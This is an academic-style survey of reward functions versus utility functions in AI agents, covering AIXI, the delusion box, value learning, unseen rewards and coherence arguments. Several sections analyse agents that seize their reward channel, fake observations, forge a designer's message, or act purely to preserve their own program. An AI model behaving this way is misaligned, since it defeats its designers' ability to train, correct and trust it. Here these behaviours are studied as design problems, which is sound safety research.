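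The r in this formula is a number that arrives at the agent's input. Suppose the designer cares about the distant lamp, which she can see, and types 1 to report that it is lit. In some of the surviving programs, the lamp may lead her to type the 1, while in others a current on the input line may produce it. The formula values a 1 equally in both cases. If AIXI finds an action that keeps the line at 1 whatever the lamp does, it prefers that action to lighting the lamp whenever lighting the lamp would sometimes yield less reward. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so that its users could not use the channel to train it for their own purposes.

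Hutter calls the sum of future rewards the agent's "utility", but this name doesn't make the received signal a measure of the outside world.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized the worry about the reward channel in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their model places a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace whatever the environment sends with anything else. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box to alter their own inputs.

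A reinforcement learning agent would use a box that let it control the reward it observes, provided it thought the box was likely enough to exist. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let p be the probability that the agent assigns to there being a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Leaving it alone gives at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in every world without a box. Programming the box therefore gives a higher expected reward when p > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that would average 0.5 without using the box uses it once p passes 2/3, and one that would average 0.9 uses it once p passes about 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for p to get that high.

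Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. Its utility function gives 1 when it reaches a goal, and the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. But the function recognises the goal from observations alone, and the agent can use the delusion box to fake them. Suppose two faked observations are enough to signal success, the agent assigns probability p to the faking working, and reaching the goal without the box takes ten actions. Faking is then worth at least p/4 and the route without the box at most 1/1024, so the agent uses the box if p exceeds 1/256. An agent given a reward function also uses the box, because both agents' objectives depend only on what they observe.

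The third agent earns utility by predicting its next observation correctly, so it would program the box to show something trivial and predict that. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to keep the box off. It tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the rest of the world from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as theorems, and the statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an idealised version that already knows its environment.

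The reinforcement learning agent can also fake its reward without altering its other observations, so it still receives accurate information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to fake the observations themselves, so they lose that information. In a further model, the environment can change the agent's code. In a simplified case of this model, a reinforcement learning agent with a box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program, because it already has the maximum reward at every step and only a change to its code can take that away.

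Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. This seems a poor choice because, although such an agent avoids the delusion box, which would let it alter its own observations, its utility function gives it no reason to help people.

### Scoring histories and scoring the model

Daniel Dewey replied in 2011 by taking the reward out of the formula. His agent chooses the action a that maximises

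Σ P(h | past, a) U(h)

where the sum runs over all complete histories h that could follow, assuming the agent continues to act well, and U is a utility function over those histories. AIXI is the special case in which U(h) adds up the rewards recorded in h. In general U can take account of the agent's actions as well as its observations, so it can give a low number to any history in which the agent reprogrammed a delusion box. The goal-seeking agent's utility could not do that. (In 2025 researchers extended AIXI itself to utilities in this general sense.)

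A designer who doesn't know the right U is no better off with this formula, so Dewey proposed an agent that learns it. His value learner replaces U(h) with an average over candidate utility functions, weighted by how probable each is after h:

Σ P(h | past, a) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

Suppose the arm assigns a 70% probability to its designer wanting the lamp lit at the end of the run, and 30% to her wanting it dark. Each candidate utility function gives 1 for the right result and 0 for the wrong one. If the arm lights the lamp straight away, its expected utility is 0.7. If it first asks her and then does what she says, its expected utility is 1, provided her answer is reliable. The arm therefore has a reason to find out what she wants, even though it never receives a reward.

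Dewey's proposal shifts the difficulty to P(U | h), which has to specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function. Suppose the lamp is stuck on and the arm cannot change it, but the arm can forge a message from the designer. If P(U | h) counts the forged message as genuine evidence, forging "I want it lit" raises the score from 0.7 to 1 without changing the lamp, as the delusion box would. The proposal therefore depends on designers being able to specify what counts as evidence and rule out such cases.

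Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, calculates utility from the agent's model of the world. The agent first learns a model q that explains its observations and actions, and the model contains hidden variables. The agent then works out how likely each possible history z of those hidden variables is, and averages:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Hibbard introduces the idea with the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness. When he watches a film on television, he receives false observations, but they change his model of a make-believe world without changing his beliefs about the real one.

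His first worked example has three hidden on–off variables, s, r and v. The agent observes s and v but never r, and at each step it earns 1 if one of its actions matches r and 0 otherwise. The variable r always takes the value s had one step earlier. The next value of s follows a fixed rule 99% of the time and is the opposite otherwise. The agent can also overwrite its observations, as with a delusion box. If it leaves them alone, it sees every s and can match r at the next step with certainty. If it overwrites them, it has to predict s from memory. Because the pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, errors build up until its guesses are no better than coin flips. The agent therefore doesn't overwrite its observations, because doing so would lower its expected score.

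The example is favourable because the score directly rewards the agent for tracking a hidden variable. Hibbard notes that an agent that has learned a deterministic environment places no value on observing it further. He also describes his argument as a demonstration by examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

A larger problem is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution is to write descriptions that the agent later matches to parts of the model, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". A description may match no part of the model, or several. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* he concedes that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may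 shoot himself while drying his hair. This reply addresses inaccurate models, but not the case where the model predicts everything correctly and the description matches the wrong part of it, such as John Smith's medical record.

### Who sees the reward, and what form it has

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites these papers when it sets aside today's reinforcement learners. It argues that such agents may hijack their own reward function, so it assumes instead that an advanced AI will have a utility function that gives value to states of affairs. Framing the choice as one between rewards and utilities obscures the difference between two problems that can occur independently. The delusion box shows a problem with objectives that depend only on the agent's observations, whereas the limits of Markov rewards in the "press exactly once" task come from adding up numbers step by step.

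Suppose the arm gets a screen that shows the lamp in the other building. Four tasks then separate the two questions:

| | A sum over steps | One number for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on what the screen shows** | show a lit lamp at as many steps as possible | show a lit lamp at exactly one step |
| **Depends on the lamp** | light the lamp at as many steps as possible | light the lamp at exactly one step |

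An arm that can fake the picture can cheat on both tasks in the top row. Replacing the reward with a utility function over whole sequences of pictures doesn't prevent this. An arm with either task in the bottom row gains nothing by faking the picture, as long as it knows that the picture is fake. Neither task in the right-hand column is a sum of Markov rewards unless the state includes a tally, whether of lit pictures or lit lamps.

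Hibbard's proposal belongs in the bottom left. His agent calculates a utility at each step, discounts it and adds it to the value of the steps that follow, as in the Bellman equation. Formally, this utility is a reward that depends on hidden states, and the agent estimates it instead of receiving it. His solution to the delusion box therefore keeps the sum and changes only what its terms depend on.

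The definition of a reward function R(s, a, s′) doesn't require the agent to see the states. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may leave much of it out. If the reward depends on the hidden state, the agent can still plan by averaging the reward over the states it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the reward is 1 when a lamp is lit and 0 when it isn't, an agent that thinks the lamp is 80% likely to be lit counts 0.8 for that step. By the law of total expectation, this doesn't change the expected return of any policy.

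### Learning from rewards the agent never sees

An agent can plan for a reward it does not see using only its beliefs about the hidden state, but it also needs evidence to learn. Vanessa Kosoy later worked out how much evidence in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. Her everyday example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice cares about the result even though she may never see it.

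Some unseen rewards are impossible to learn about. Suppose the arm knows that one of its two actions, pressing or waiting, lights the lamp at each step, but it has no screen or other clue to which. It should always take the action that works, but no experience will tell it which one that is. If it assigns each action the same probability of working, its expected reward is 1/2 per step whatever it does, while an agent that knew which action works would get 1.

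Learning theorists call this shortfall regret, which is the difference between the reward the agent expects to receive and the reward it would receive if it had known the true environment from the start. Averaging the reward over the agent's beliefs hides this difference, because the average is 1/2 for both actions. Even an agent that knew the true environment would appear to receive only 1/2, so the regret would appear to be zero. The averaged reward is therefore enough for choosing actions but not for judging whether the agent can learn its task.

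Kosoy's remedy is to let rewards depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. She defines an "instrumental state" by the probabilities of everything the agent would observe under every course of action it might take. Two situations that the agent could not tell apart by any course of action are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward of a probabilistic mixture of two such states must be the weighted average of their rewards, as in the vNM theorem, and small changes in the state must not make the reward jump. She proves that for any reward function meeting these conditions, there is an experiment, certain to end eventually, whose average result equals the reward at the moment the experiment began.

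The experiment may reduce the agent's reward. In one of her examples, an agent makes paperclips from scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. It has to look now and then to learn which levers work, then keep the shutter closed while it makes paperclips it can't see. In another, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees the colour of every ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't observe the reward even though it can observe the full state. It can weigh a few balls to find out.

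Kosoy proves a regret bound for problems like the second, where the agent observes the state but has to learn what it means for the reward. The proof also needs two conditions. The experiments must end within a bounded expected time, because an agent can't learn much from a test that may take almost forever. There must also be no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never recover from.

The agent's own destruction is usually such a trap, and it causes a second problem. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save a person only by stepping in front of a bullet. The goal is for the person to survive, but if a destroyed robot observes nothing, its instrumental state is the same whether the person lives or dies, so the reward must be the same too. A reward on the hidden state of a POMDP can differ between the two outcomes, so a robot that already believes its body will stop the bullet can plan the sacrifice.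 However, Kosoy's guarantee that the robot could learn to pursue such a goal no longer applies. She suggests that an adviser who knows the traps might restore the guarantee, but leaves the proof to future work.

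## Translating between reward and utility, 2018 to 2025

Hibbard and Kosoy changed what a reward can depend on but kept the sum over steps. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong examined the sum itself, asking when an agent with a utility function would choose the same policies as an agent with a reward function. He concluded that either kind of objective can replace the other if runs have a fixed length, but not always if runs never end.

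### Runs of fixed length

Converting a reward function into a utility function is easier than the reverse. If the agent knows that it will act exactly n times, we can define the utility of each world as the total reward along the complete history that world contains. At any point in the run, the expected utility is then the reward collected so far plus the expected future reward. The agent cannot change the reward it has already collected, so a utility maximiser and a reward maximiser rank their remaining options identically.

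The other direction has to split a single number into payments. Suppose first that the utility function u also covers unfinished histories and gives 0 to the empty one. Bowling and colleagues then reward each step with the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step, and h·t is the history with that step added. If a run passes through the histories h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, its rewards add up to

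[u(h₁) − 0] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ).

Every term except u(hₙ) is added once and subtracted once, so the sum equals u(hₙ), the utility of the complete history.

In the task of pressing the button exactly once in three steps, let u be 1 for any history with exactly one press so far and 0 for any other. The first press then earns 1, the second costs 1, and nothing else earns or costs anything:

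| Run | u after each step | Reward at each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait, press, wait | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| press, wait, press | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| press, press, press | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 0 |
| wait, wait, wait | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The intermediate utilities cancel out of the total, so a designer could set them all to 0 and give the whole reward on the last step. Policies would rank the same, but the arm would get no feedback until the run ended, which usually makes learning slower.

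Armstrong's utility function covers only complete worlds, so he needs another way to value unfinished histories. He picks an arbitrary reference policy π′ and assigns each unfinished history the utility the agent would expect if it followed π′ from then on. If π′ always waits, this gives the values in the table. If π′ always presses, the history "wait, wait" is worth 1, because the press at the third step would be the only one. The arm then earns its reward after two waits, before it has pressed, and loses it if it waits a third time. The totals are the same under both reference policies.

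The converted reward depends on the agent's beliefs, so errors in those beliefs can make it wrong. Suppose the utility is 1 if the distant lamp, now dark, is lit at the end of the run, and π′ always waits. If an arm believes its first press has an 80% chance of lighting the lamp, it earns 0.8 for that press. If the chance is really 30%, the reward should have been 0.3, while the utility function needs no correction. Armstrong notes that the equivalence requires exact expected values, so he has established it only for logically omniscient agents, which know everything that follows from their beliefs. He thinks that in practice utility functions are most useful when designers know which outcome they want, and rewards are most useful when designers know which moves are good but not necessarily where the moves should lead.

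### The price in memory

The converted reward usually depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing it can require a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent or observer may not have. To get a Markov reward, they need a fifth axiom in addition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. State augmentation can also make the reward Markov, but how much larger the state becomes depends on how many facts about the past the task needs.

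Sometimes one extra bit is enough. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) gives the example of rewarding an agent only the first time it achieves a goal, where the bit records whether it has achieved the goal before. Pressing exactly once needs the three-valued tally, which triples the number of states. Discounting also requires the step number. A run of 30 steps then has at most 3 × 30 = 90 combinations of tally and step, compared with more than a billion histories.

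Other tasks don't allow this saving. Suppose the arm can either press or wait at each of 15 steps and must then repeat the same sequence. Each sequence requires a different continuation, so after step 15 the state has to distinguish all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of them, and each extra step to memorise doubles that number.

Other tasks depend on the whole past, but only through a few numbers. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers an agent with several objectives that have different discounts. The objectives' relative weights change during the run, and the agent can track them with one running factor per objective. Each factor can take many values, but the agent doesn't need to store the history that produced it.

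Reward machines are a compact way to write down such a memory. For the button task, the machine's states are the three values of the tally, and it gives a reward of 1 for moving to "once" and −1 for moving to "more than once". *Reward Machines* shows that the reward is Markov if we treat each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. A reward that is already Markov needs a machine with only one state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises the machines to represent noisy rewards, which standard machines can't represent because they output fixed rewards.

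In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) get around the limit on counting by using a monitor that can store variables. Their example is the task of observing an event A some number of times and then an event B equally often. We can build a reward machine for any particular number, but no single machine works for all numbers. With the monitor, one counter covers every case. However, this can make the augmented state space infinite, and the usual convergence guarantees for learning with a table of values no longer hold.

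Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether the agent has to see the memory. Their agent moved around a grid and had to visit the letters A, B, C and D in order. Moving to C could be progress or a mistake, depending on what the agent had visited before. When the agent could see the monitor's state, it learned to succeed consistently within 1,000 episodes, even without rewards for intermediate stages. It didn't learn the task reliably with an earlier system that computed the reward from the same specification but hid the monitor's state. The environment was tiny, but we should expect this result, since an agent that sees only its current square can't tell whether moving to C is progress or a mistake.

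### Runs that never end

Even if runs never end, a reward function is still easy to convert to a utility function if rewards are bounded and discounted. Armstrong defines the utility of a world as the discounted return of its history. If no reward exceeds l in absolute value, then no utility exceeds l/(1 − γ) in absolute value, where γ is the discount factor.

The converse is harder. With a discount, the changes in utility no longer telescope, so Armstrong divides each reward by its discount, the same repair as in the discounted button task. Writing V(hₘ) for the expected utility of following π′ after the m-step history hₘ, the reward at step m becomes

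[V(hₘ) − V(hₘ₋₁)] / γᵐ⁻¹.

(His own formula weights the first reward differently from the rest, which can distort the first choice, but this version avoids that problem.) After m steps, the discounted rewards add up to V(hₘ), apart from a constant. But because there is no last step, V(hₘ) never becomes the actual utility and is always an estimate of what would happen if the agent switched to π′.

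Armstrong therefore requires a utility function that "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning that after any m-step history, the expected utilities of any two policies differ by less than some bound f(m) that shrinks to zero as m grows. The agent's later choices then matter less and less, so V(hₘ) approaches the right value and the converted reward leads to the same policies as the utility.

His counterexample has two actions, and the utility is 1 if the agent never takes the second and 0 otherwise. For the arm, the second action would be pressing. After a thousand waits, a policy that keeps waiting is worth 1 and a policy that presses is worth 0, so the condition fails. If π′ always presses, every unfinished history is worth 0, so all the converted rewards are 0 and the arm is indifferent between waiting forever and pressing at once.

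But the conversion succeeds if the reference policy π′ always waits. A history is then worth 1 until the first press and 0 afterwards. The arm gets a reward of 0 for waiting and −1/γᵗ⁻¹ for a first press at step t. After discounting, this penalty is exactly 1 whenever the press happens, so the expected return is minus the probability of ever pressing, which ranks all policies correctly. A reward for the task therefore does exist, and the counterexample shows a weakness in one choice of π′. Before discounting, however, the penalty grows without limit the later the first press comes. With γ = 0.9, it is 1 at the first step and about 37,600 at step 101.

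No bounded reward can do the same, even if it may depend on the whole history. Suppose some reward of at most l in size ranked all policies as the utility does. Consider the policies that press once, at step t, and otherwise wait. They all have utility 0, so they must all have the same expected return c, whatever t is. Now compare one of them with waiting for ever. The two behave identically before step t, so their expected returns differ by at most

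2lγᵗ⁻¹/(1 − γ).

This difference approaches zero as t grows, while the return of the pressing policies stays at c. Waiting forever must therefore also have an expected return of c, although the utility function ranks it above all the others.

The problem can extend beyond the lower ranks. A simple Markov reward of 1 for each wait makes waiting for ever the best policy if the arm fully controls the button, but it can fail when chance is involved. Suppose the arm must choose between two motors. One has a 50% chance of jerking into the button at step 1, the other has a 60% chance of doing so at step 100, and neither presses it otherwise. The first motor is better under the utility function. With a penalty of 1 for a first press and γ = 0.9, the first motor has an expected return of −0.5 and the second about −0.00002, so the arm chooses the second. With a discount factor above about 0.9982 it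 would choose the first, but a longer delay would need a factor even closer to 1.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no translation of safety objectives into discounted rewards can guarantee that the best policies for the reward are always best for the objective, if the translation must produce a reward machine without knowing the transition probabilities. Safety objectives require the agent to avoid certain states forever. The same result holds for objectives that require the agent to eventually reach a state.

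Designers can still use an imperfect method to find a policy if they check the result against the original goal. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. A planner that samples possible futures suggests actions, a learning algorithm turns the suggestions into a finite controller, and a separate program checks whether the controller avoids the bad states forever with more than the required probability. If the check fails, the learning algorithm revises the controller. The guarantee depends only on the check, so the planner can be wrong. The method may never find a suitable controller, though, because the general problem is undecidable.

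### How fast the future must fade

In another of Armstrong's examples, the utility does asymptotically ignore the future, but the reward still grows without limit. Each press at step i now adds βⁱ to the utility, for some β between 0 and 1. The converted reward for that press is βⁱ/γⁱ⁻¹, which grows whenever β is larger than γ. (The post has the inequality the wrong way round.) With β = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, the total utility stays below 20, but the reward for a press at step 101 is about 212.

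The designer could avoid this by setting γ to 0.95, so that every press earns the same reward. To rule that out, Armstrong replaces βⁱ with 1/i². The total utility still can't exceed about 1.64, but 1/i² eventually shrinks more slowly than the discount for any γ below 1, so the reward per press eventually grows. With γ = 0.99, a press at step 100 earns about 0.0003 and a press at step 2,000 earns about 133.

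Both of Armstrong's examples follow from one test. Under a bounded reward, the returns of two continuations of the same m-step history can differ by at most a constant times γᵐ. Because vNM utilities are unique up to scale and zero point, the return must be a rescaled version of the utility to rank all policies the same way. So the continuations' utilities can also differ by at most a constant times γᵐ. If utility differences always stay within this limit, Armstrong's conversion produces a bounded reward. In the task of never pressing, the difference stays at 1 after any number of waits. With weights of 1/i², the difference after m waits is about 1/m, which shrinks more slowly than γᵐ.

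A weaker condition is enough for learning. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every margin ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps differ in value by at most ε. Discounted sums of bounded rewards have this property. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the first 73 steps determine the return to within 0.01.

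Yang and colleagues prove that any uniformly continuous objective is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable: some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that depends only on the desired accuracy, the desired confidence, and the number of states and actions. They prove this by cutting off every run after H steps, which changes the objective very little and leaves an ordinary finite problem. Armstrong's utility with weights of 1/i² is uniformly continuous because all presses after step H together add less than 1/H. An agent can therefore learn a nearly optimal policy for it, even though no bounded discounted reward expresses it.

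"Never press" is not continuous, since two histories can agree for any number of steps and still have utilities of 1 and 0. Yang and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the discontinuity alone doesn't make the task unlearnable. Still, a motor that slips once in a million steps will probably look perfect in a test of a thousand steps, even though it is certain to press the button over an endless run. The same researchers had earlier proved that objectives written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always" and "eventually", are not PAC-learnable over infinite runs.

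### AIXI with a general utility function

Continuity was also the condition for giving AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement learning agent, a utility function. Attempts to do this go back at least to 2012, when Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* discussed a version by Anja, a LessWrong author, that replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire history of actions and observations. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) developed a rigorous version for any continuous utility function over histories. Their agent keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of programs but needs no reward input, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

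Some of the programs AIXI uses to predict its inputs stop making predictions. Suppose that, after a certain history, programs with 10% of the weight never produce another input. The probabilities of all possible next inputs then add up to only 90%. AIXI can't exclude such programs, because no algorithm can decide in general which programs will go on producing output. With ordinary rewards, an agent can count what it has collected so far, but a general utility function over infinite histories is undefined for a history that breaks off.

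One reading treats the missing 10% as the probability that the agent dies, which requires the designer to also assign a utility to every finite history. The other treats it as ignorance: the programs give no information about what comes next, so the 10% could belong to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate this case with the Choquet integral, a tool from imprecise probability theory that assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

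The two readings can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the run breaks off before the payment. The rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If breaking off means death, always taking action 2 is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

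so the agent should play safe. Under the other reading, a broken-off run continues in the worst possible way, but the lowest reward in this environment is 1. The missing probability then contributes another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and the agent should always take action 2.

The disagreement disappears if the rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then adds nothing, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value equals AIXI's usual value in this case. Earlier researchers had noticed that, under the death reading, an agent whose rewards are all negative has a reason to seek death.

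Wyeth doubts that the missing probability represents the agent's death. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, he argues that programs tend to stop after histories that are simple to describe, most of which may have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed and still predict further inputs, such as darkness. These objections seem right, but they don't justify assuming the worst, and Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to do so. Another option is to redistribute the missing probability among the programs that still make predictions. A commenter defended some pessimism, arguing that an agent can't optimise what it knows nothing about, so those outcomes will probably be worse than the ones it controls.

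Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. Roughly, we can take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the upper limit over all policies. Because there are only finitely many actions and observations at each step, we can choose a subsequence whose policies agree for more and more steps and so converge to a limiting policy. Since the utility function is continuous, the limiting policy's expected utility equals that upper limit.

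They also study how far a computer could approximate the agent's expected utility. If an algorithm can approximate the utility function from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value without showing how close they are, then the worst-case expected utility can be approximated in the same way. This may not be possible under the death reading, because a program that has produced nothing so far may still produce something later, so an estimate of the probability of death may have to come down again. This favours the worst-case reading on grounds of convenience, but it does not make any version of AIXI computable. In *aixi with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs, and doubts that it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

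Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent gets a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward for taking it at step t is 1 − 1/t, undiscounted. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. It is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing.

Goals that depend on the infinite tail of a run often have no optimal policy, but some do. For the goal "never press", waiting forever is optimal even though the utility is discontinuous. It is 0 however late the first press comes, and 1 if there is no press. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the utility approaches 1 as the press moves later but is 0 if the agent never presses, so the agent can approach the highest value but not reach it. Their objective is already an undiscounted sum of rewards, so rewriting it as a reward wouldn't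 help. Adding a discount would make it continuous but would also change the goal; with γ = 0.9, the best time to press is step 4.

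## Objections to utility functions, 2018 to 2023

A utility function over histories can express everything that a reward can, and more. Some critics object that any behaviour maximises some such function, so we can't predict anything about an agent from knowing that it maximises utility. Others object that these functions still leave out some preferences that people have, such as wanting to toss a coin when two people have an equal claim to something.

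### Any behaviour maximises some utility

The charge of emptiness began as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. Suppose a woman prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple, and pays a cent for every swap she prefers. A trader can swap her apple for chocolate, the chocolate for a banana, and the banana for the original apple, leaving her three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument is that a highly intelligent agent would avoid such losses, and an agent that avoids all of them must maximise expected utility. Because many people consider expected utility maximisers dangerous, intelligence alone would seem to make an agent dangerous.

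In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) grants that a powerful agent should look to us like an expected utility maximiser. He argues that this tells us little, because every policy is optimal for some utility function over histories. His version of the construction takes a policy that picks a definite action after every history, and assigns a utility of 1 to each step at which the agent takes that action and 0 to every other step. The policy therefore scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour scores less.

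For example, suppose the robot arm presses its button whenever the digit of π for that step is odd. The first five digits are 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, so it presses, presses, waits, presses and presses. Under Shah's utility function this behaviour scores 5, always pressing scores 4 and always waiting scores 1. The policy gets the maximum score even if the environment is random.

The construction needs a small change if the agent can end the run, because disobeying the policy can then score higher than following it. Suppose the policy is to switch off at the first step and, if the agent is still on, to wait. An agent that switches off scores 1, and the run ends. An agent that disobeys at the first step and then waits for two steps scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

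An arm that follows the digits of π doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense, and has no reason to acquire resources or resist shutdown. Shah concludes that the known dangers come from goal-directed agents and explicit reward maximisers, and that the coherence theorems don't imply that an AI system must be either. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with him but describes the issue as more complex than he did.

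The money pump argument is also much weaker when outcomes are histories. A post from AI Impacts, a research group, describes an imaginary airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger. Someone who flies out and back has paid to end up where she started, but she wanted the trip. The woman with the fruit could likewise value the swapping. One reply, from the discussion under the LessWrong post *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*, applies the argument to the agent's own deliberation, with no trader involved. An agent that keeps replacing its provisional choice in a circle loses thinking time and never gets to act. It would do better to treat the three options as equal and look for a fourth.

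Defenders of the original argument can also add a premise about training. Reinforcement learning usually scores agents on results, so an agent that spends resources only to end up where it started scores badly, and training removes this behavior. This seems a sound reason to expect such training to produce fairly goal-directed agents. But the premise is about how people build agents, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about utility.

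Shah's construction matches an agent only on which policy is best. The agent's full ranking of policies can still violate the axioms, as the preference for pressing with a probability of at least one half does. Any behaviour can therefore be described as maximising some utility function, but a utility function cannot express every set of preferences.

### Simple utilities and stated preferences

A defender of utility theory in the same LessWrong discussion conceded that the theory rules out no policy, and proposed adding an assumption of simplicity. If we expect capable agents to have simple utility functions and simple beliefs, we get different predictions than if we expect them to have simple policies.

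Suppose we have watched the arm press its button whenever its screen shows a dark lamp. An electrician then moves the wire from the button to a lever, in full view of the arm. The simple policy "press when the screen is dark" predicts that the arm will keep pressing the button. The simple utility "the more steps with the lamp lit, the better", together with correct beliefs about the wire, predicts that it will pull the lever. The defender's main evidence was that people in unfamiliar situations often behave in the second way when they have time to think.

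The reply assumes that the behaviour of capable agents has a simple explanation of this kind. When asked to justify this assumption, the defender was unsure and suggested that someone might rework the coherence arguments to include simplicity.

The appeal to simplicity also assumes a measure under which aimless behaviour is complicated, and description length isn't such a measure. "Match the digits of π" is a very short utility function for aimless behaviour. Shah's construction turns a policy into a utility function by adding a fixed amount of text, and an instruction to plan turns a utility function and a set of beliefs into a policy by adding another fixed amount. Length alone therefore can't favour goals over rules by very much. To predict that the arm will pull the lever, we have to favour utility functions that are simple to state in terms of lamps over those that are simple to state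 in terms of the arm's own movements. That preference may be reasonable, but it already contains most of what "goal-directed" means.

An opponent in the discussion cited people who follow moral rules. Many people live by something like "never lie", which is short as a policy but awkward as a utility function. The defender agreed that a simple policy is often the better description and wanted utilities only as a second tool.

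The other reply, which doesn't depend on prediction, is that we also use utility functions to state what we want. A designer who writes "one point for every step with the lamp lit" has ruled out almost every policy, even though each of those policies is best under some other function. Shah starts from behaviour and finds a utility function that fits it, whereas the designer starts from the function. This seems to me to answer the charge of emptiness completely for designers, though it assumes that a utility function can express what they want.

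### Value without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski accepts expected utility reasoning but objects to a view of its inputs that he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, the agent's preferences come from a utility function on worlds, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

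If a world is a list of facts about quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. The function also leaves no room for uncertainty about value once all the physical facts are known. And if physicists adopt a theory that replaces quarks with something else, the function no longer has the right kind of input.

Demski's main example concerns the requirement that utility be computable. An agent can push a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever pushes the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as a string of digits such as 0001…, with a 1 on the day of the push. A program can read the string and print 10 when it finds a 1, but it never finishes reading an endless string of zeros. It can't stop after a million zeros and print something close to −10, because the next digit may be a 1. So no program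 computes this utility function, even though the function is simple to state, and like the goal "never press", it isn't continuous.

A supporter of reductive utility may be glad to exclude such cases because they lead to paradoxes. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day on any day, but it loses if it always waits. Anyone who considers the preference legitimate needs another framework, and Demski takes one from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

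In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, both probability and value attach to propositions, such as "the lamp is lit". A world would be a proposition so detailed that nothing could be added to it, and the framework doesn't need any. It requires that values stay consistent when we split a proposition A by any further proposition B:

V(A) = [P(A and B) V(A and B) + P(A and not B) V(A and not B)] / P(A)

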